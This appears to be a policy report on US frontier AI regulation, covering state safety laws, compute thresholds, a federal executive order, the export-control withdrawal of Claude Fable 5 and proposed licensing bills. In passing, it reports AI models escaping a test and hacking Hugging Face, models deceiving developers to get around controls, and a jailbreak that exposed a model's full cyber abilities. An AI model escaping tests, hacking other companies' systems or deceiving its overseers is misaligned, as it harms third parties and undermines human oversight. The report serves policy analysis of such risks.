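Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have the heaviest duties. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it will take, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's definition of catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes deaths, and the harm must come from a single incident of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision.

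A developer in California must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions by the day it releases the model. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries give California some information about dangers that arise before release, which China's filing system does not cover.

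The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, which became law in March 2026 and brought it close to California's SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. For example, New York has a dedicated office to oversee developers.

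| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
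| New whistleblower protection | Staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | None | Employees who raise AI safety concerns |

The 72-hour deadline gives officials a better chance to limit the damage from a cyberattack, though a developer may not know the cause by then. Illinois requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar rule.

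The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large, and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of annual revenue. A developer that breaks an American state law probably has more to fear from bad publicity, or from customers and insurers who learn of the violation.

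Employees may be the first to know that a developer has ignored its framework. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. An engineer who trains models and sees a colleague discard a worrying test result may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected legal violation, but a dangerous decision that the developer's framework allows may not be one.

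The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. All three state laws already let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

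### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the results to write better rules.

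John Bailey also considers mandated transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), his comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, while a transparency law at least holds developers to their safety commitments. For example, a state that had written its own list of tests in 2024 would probably have focused on what chatbots say and missed agents that break into other companies' computers.

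The argument is convincing for disclosure, but the laws do much more to establish trust than to provide verification. Developers write the summaries that California receives, and SB 53 gives the state no routine right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed a framework should be, which affects how much there is to verify.

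Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law also has rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. A developer operating in all three states would be subject to all three laws, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for its fee.

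### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards only if a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. Its new model can guide a beginner through nine of the ten steps. The developer publishes this result, explains that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the extra safeguards. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer had followed its framework.

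The states can do little about this release. California can fine a developer for leaving a required topic out of its framework, breaking the framework or making misleading statements about risk, but this developer has done none of these things. SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so the standard of proof is whatever the developer has chosen. In the EU, the Commission could still order the company to reduce a systemic risk if it had strong enough evidence, but the state laws give regulators no equivalent power over a developer that has complied.

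The developer could also start with a stricter framework and relax it before the release. SB 53 requires it to publish any important change and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not need officials' approval. Critics could at least compare the two versions.

The penalties may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A company that promises three outside tests of every model can be fined for carrying out only two, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to use outside tests "where appropriate". Competition could counter this if large customers preferred developers that make specific promises, but individual chatbot users are unlikely to read the frameworks.

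Following a framework does not automatically protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim if someone is hurt, and the published framework might help to show that the company knew about a danger. But a lawsuit would usually come too late to prevent a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have made the duty of care explicit for the largest risks. Under SB 53, the state can respond to a weak framework mainly by publicising its weaknesses and changing the law.

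### OpenAI and the first year of SB 53

The first disputes under SB 53 have concerned whether OpenAI kept its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the rule, it could explain what it had intended, an advantage firms do not normally have in a dispute over a law.

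The group made another complaint in September, saying that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check whether such assessments have been published, but they would need access to the model to check whether the tests in them were any good.

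The law failed more seriously in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho 2026: *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

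IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a different explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. Wiener has said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill defined incidents more broadly and did not require an injury. But it used the same compute threshold, so if McCandlish is right, it would not have covered the hack either.

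OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, claiming that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). California could therefore investigate an incident that OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53, but only because the state had learned of the hack in another way.

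The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027.

### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers and regulators need not agree on what counts as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of SB 1047 chose 10^26 operations as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that catastrophic risks begin at that point.

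SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. New York's law has a largely identical scope, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and Dunne finds that Illinois's law has the same scope and definitions.

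Developers and regulators could still disagree about which operations this wording covers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The developer also used 10^25 operations on another model that wrote some of the training data. If these count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies. SB 53 does not specifically address such data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that continue to learn in use. They warn that states could give different answers, and that developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

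The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers a question, so a developer can make a model more capable without moving it closer to the threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better on many tasks when it had longer to reason. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

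*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, so including the later stages of training does not bring these models above the threshold. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its other models. But SB 53's duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above the threshold, so the company would not legally have to publish one for most of its 2026 models.

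McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended a threshold of 10^25. This would match the European threshold, and he thought it could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The lower threshold might not stay effective for long, though. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to produce the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, just above the proposed threshold. A lower threshold would also cover older and weaker models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

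Kaplan considers a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. It improves on counting operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it does not include what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

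### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating large developers instead of particular models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing. They estimate that only five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, and their products also change quickly.

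Under a company-based rule, requirements could apply to all of a covered company's relevant activities, including how it protects valuable algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff. Officials could also examine a model during training, when dangerous behaviour may first appear. Anthropic, for example, could not leave a model out of its reports on the grounds that an efficient algorithm had kept its training below 10^26 operations.

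The state laws already base their heaviest duties partly on a company's revenue, but the company must first train a model above the compute threshold, and many of the duties apply only to such models. Revenue is a poor way to decide which companies to cover, because a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell would not count as large. A threshold based on research spending would include it.

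A company-based law could miss a small firm that copied a leading model cheaply or found a much more efficient way to train one. It would also burden a large company whose research was harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses may have a role. Combining the approaches sensibly might mean covering every large developer, plus any smaller one whose model scored high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities, though this would require someone to run the tests.

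On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several bills that would go beyond SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports two of them, AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would regulate what companies do before release by setting proportional limits on the computing they use for AI research and making them wait before using a new model for that research. It would apply the company-based approach much more strictly than Ball and Ramakrishnan do in their paper, which does not endorse any particular restrictions. To enforce SB 27, California would have to decide which computing counts as research and find a way to check the companies' figures.

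## The US government's review of frontier models and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

California, New York and Illinois let developers decide when to release a frontier model, and no federal law requires them to ask permission. But in June 2026 a federal directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, three days after launch. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of such models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

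### From Mythos to the executive order

Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers to report test results at the start of his second term. His administration became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the general public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match Mythos, so the government could no longer rely on one company's restraint.

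The same month, Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the review under discussion to the FDA's approval of drugs. Unlike the FDA's rules, the order Trump signed on 2 June neither required developers to prove that their models were safe and effective nor barred release until the government approved them.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. For example, Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Only Section 3 deals with the release of new models. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a two-part review.

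The first part, in Section 3(a), is a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The test does not measure other dangers, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen. Developers cannot run the classified test themselves, and officials share the results only "as appropriate".

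Under Section 3(b), developers who choose to take part can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners, not the public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the partners receive it on 31 March, the public might wait until April or until June, because the order does not specify how long the partners should have exclusive access.

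Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out blocking a model, because Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 50 days.

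The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short. The order relied on existing budgets. It did not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, and the department would not tell Axios why.

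### The launch and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that limited its use for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only a small group could use it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. It says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that works for a wide range of requests. Sources told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the government had made clear this release would be the first test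 case for the new order. But the order was only a week old, and the review it called for was not due until August.

On Friday 12 June, after a series of phone calls, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

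Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm notes that even companies with only American staff could lose service, because many had built Fable 5 into their own software.

### The evidence and the chance to reply

The government's evidence came from other companies. An administration official told Fox Business that AI experts at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and that Amazon and five other companies testing the model had then found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security. It had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models,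 although it also develops its own.

Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

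These accounts may not fully contradict each other. A method demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Anthropic could say only that it believed it had seen the report behind the directive. But the government has not published a technical assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the workaround gave users all of Mythos 5's abilities or only a small part of them.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The administration official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Even by the government's account, Anthropic received a few phone calls on one day and no written evidence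 to respond to.

Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard of proof. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to monitor for their use. If one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, it argued, developers could release almost nothing new. This argument is strong if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic believed, but it does not address the government's claim that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

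### Whether using a model is an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

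Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the directive required a licence for every foreign national, whether a Canadian nurse or a Russian intelligence officer. The firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

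Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that access to a model might give away some of its technology. Foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this argument unpersuasive because export rules do not treat finished software this way. Giving a program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program. The government's position was probably stronger for foreign employees who could handle the model's weights, although the jailbreak had nothing to do with them.

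Members of Congress also asked, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

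An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the directive a week later, so there may be nothing left for a court to decide. If no court rules on it, the government could still use the same legal theory against another model.

### The case for acting quickly

Waiting for a full investigation could have been dangerous. A known jailbreak can spread online within hours, and attackers can keep using the flaws they found with the model even after it is withdrawn. A withdrawal, by contrast, is easy to reverse. The government could not publish the details of the jailbreak without helping attackers. It had no law designed for recalling an AI model, but export controls at least let it act quickly.

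The argument resembles the earlier one about irreversible harm. Suppose that keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days cost its users and Anthropic $500 million, and that the feared cyberattack would do $50 billion of damage. The pause was worthwhile on average if it reduced the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point (0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million). On the evening of 12 June, officials could reasonably have believed that it would reduce the risk by that much, without being able to prove it.

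How much the withdrawal reduced the danger depends on Fable 5's marginal risk, meaning the danger it added beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected almost nobody. Withdrawing Mythos 5 could even have increased the danger, because some of its users were defending important systems.

The need for speed also becomes a weaker excuse with time. It could justify a temporary order on the Friday evening, followed by a written explanation to Anthropic and a technical review within days, but it does not explain why the public still had no account of the evidence after the emergency ended. The FAA also acted quickly when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but it named the evidence that had led it to reverse its position.

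### How access returned

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted use of Mythos 5, the more powerful model, by "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described these partners to Fortune (2026) as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because the danger depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do.

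The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access resumed the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which could refer to a better defence against jailbreaks or to a political demand.

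Writing for the Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) said that the new safeguards limited what Fable 5 could do and switched users to weaker models more often. The changes may have made the model safer, but the government did not announce a test that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

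### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, then limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. He was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

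Twelve days later, on 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. There was no public sign of a legal order. OpenAI may have agreed to a staged release partly because it thought this was sensible, and the executive order does encourage early access for trusted partners. But it agreed while Fable 5 was still offline, and it could see what might happen if it refused.

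The agencies finished designing the voluntary review at about the time the order required. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials were to discuss it with companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed basic questions about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Nobody outside the process knew which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

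The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. A published list of hacking tasks would help developers train their models for the test and might help attackers. But the government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for asking a developer to wait and the appeal process without revealing the tasks. Drug companies, for example, know how the FDA reaches a decision before they know the outcome.

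The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, although outsiders cannot confirm this without the text. An exemption would have some practical basis, since export rules already make an exception for widely distributed software and American officials could not stop people from downloading a Chinese model. But if the aim is to reduce risk, it would leave out the models for which a check before release is most valuable. The Commerce Department could end public access to Fable 5 in one evening because everyone reached the model through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, but it could not have withdrawn published weights in the same way.

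### The SI Force and its deadline for auditors

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, while Trump called the accord "morally binding". A few days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

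The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice chairs include Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It cannot license a model, fine a developer or order a recall, though some of its members run agencies with their own legal powers.

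The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in February 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves, a wider scope than the June order's. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

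The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force agreed on deadlines with the six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

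The commitments are not legally binding, so a company that missed the December deadline would not owe a fine or have to withdraw a model. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, then give the auditor no access until the spring and release new models in the meantime. Illinois law will require annual audits, but only from 2028.

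The deadline may still have some effect, since it is public and easy to check, and a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face legal action for deceiving customers or investors. A company might also worry about annoying an administration that has already forced one model off the market. That threat gives the pledge some force, but it does not establish what an auditor should examine or what counts as safe enough.

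### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and Londoño, a libertarian, both conclude that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Conner calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Londoño calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Their agreement is some evidence for this conclusion because they have different political reasons to dislike the arrangement, although both rely mainly on the same two cases.

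| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to government action | A high score on a classified cyber test | A reported jailbreak after release | A preview before release |
| What the developer had to show | Nothing, because the review is voluntary | Enough to satisfy the Commerce Department | Enough to satisfy the administration |
| Standard of proof | None for safety | Not published | Not published |
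| If the evidence was inconclusive | Release goes ahead | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Limited release |

GPT-5.6 is the better evidence for their claim. The action against Fable 5 came after release, so it was closer to a product recall, and hostility between the administration and Anthropic may have contributed to it. Since February, the Defense Department had been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI had no comparable dispute, but it still asked the government before the launch, accepted a delay and waited for approval, much as a company applying for a licence would.

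Calling the arrangement a licensing system is still a slight overstatement. A developer that releases a model without asking permission breaks no federal law, so the government would need another power to stop the release, and that power might not survive a court challenge. Two cases within a month are also too few to establish what the government does routinely. The framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether developers now wait for approval of every major model or only discuss their plans with officials.

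The American drug law of 1938 is a closer comparison. It let a company sell a new drug unless officials intervened, just as an AI developer can release a model unless the administration objects. But the drug law limited how long officials could delay, specified the grounds for refusal and required them to offer the company a hearing. AI developers have none of these protections, which is why Londoño considers the current process worse than a formal approval system, though he opposes both.

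The secrecy also creates risks for the public. An administration could delay a model because its developer had criticised the president, or clear a dangerous one because its developer was an ally, and outsiders would struggle to detect either. Conner imagines a government that chooses one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nothing in the June order would let the excluded party find out or appeal.

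Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to create that power and to require disclosure and judicial review when a president uses it. Londoño also wants Congress to set a process, limited to significant risks. On the day it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

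## Bills in Congress for licensing and independent verification

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a legal process for stopping a dangerous AI model. The government had no such process when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who tests the models and whether developers must wait for approval.

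### Approval, evaluators or verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would create a licensing system under which developers could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Private bodies licensed by the government, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would check developers' safety claims. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and inconclusive evidence would keep the model off the market.

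The SAFE AI Act is a draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". That places the burden of proof on developers, but the Secretary would still have to decide to block a model, so doubts about its safety might not always prevent its release.

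SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as hacking another company.

Government testing has had support from both parties before. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying.

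Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check developers, but the bill would set no binding federal safety standards. A release would go ahead unless the government used its power to stop it.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company | IVOs |
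| What the developer must do | Win approval before release | Meet government safety standards | Undergo verification, without a binding federal standard |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | No release | The Commerce Secretary decides whether to block | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |

### Start dates and appeals

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A much earlier date could also cause trouble, because officials would first have to write the standards and hire evaluators. The EU postponed its high-risk rules after falling behind on similar work.

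Congress could reduce the delay by starting some duties sooner, such as incident reporting, which does not depend on new safety tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, would give the government six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires.

The bills have little time to pass. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. SAFE's sponsors are still asking experts for comments. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

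Jacobs and her colleagues promise "due process" under SAFE. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets companies ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Unless Congress wrote a different rule into the bills, a developer could use this law to challenge a refusal or blocking order under any of them. Congress exempted export controls from most such challenges, so the bills would probably give developers a stronger right of appeal than Anthropic had in June.

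A court can also order an agency to make an overdue decision, though it normally can't tell the agency what to decide. This would give some protection to a MONITOR applicant that received no answer. But an eight-month appeal would be of little use if competitors would surpass the applicant's model within six months.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The first FRONTIER Act had support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, whose 269-page draft had appeared seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

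The July bill had three levels of duties. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also write a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. These developers would have to publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

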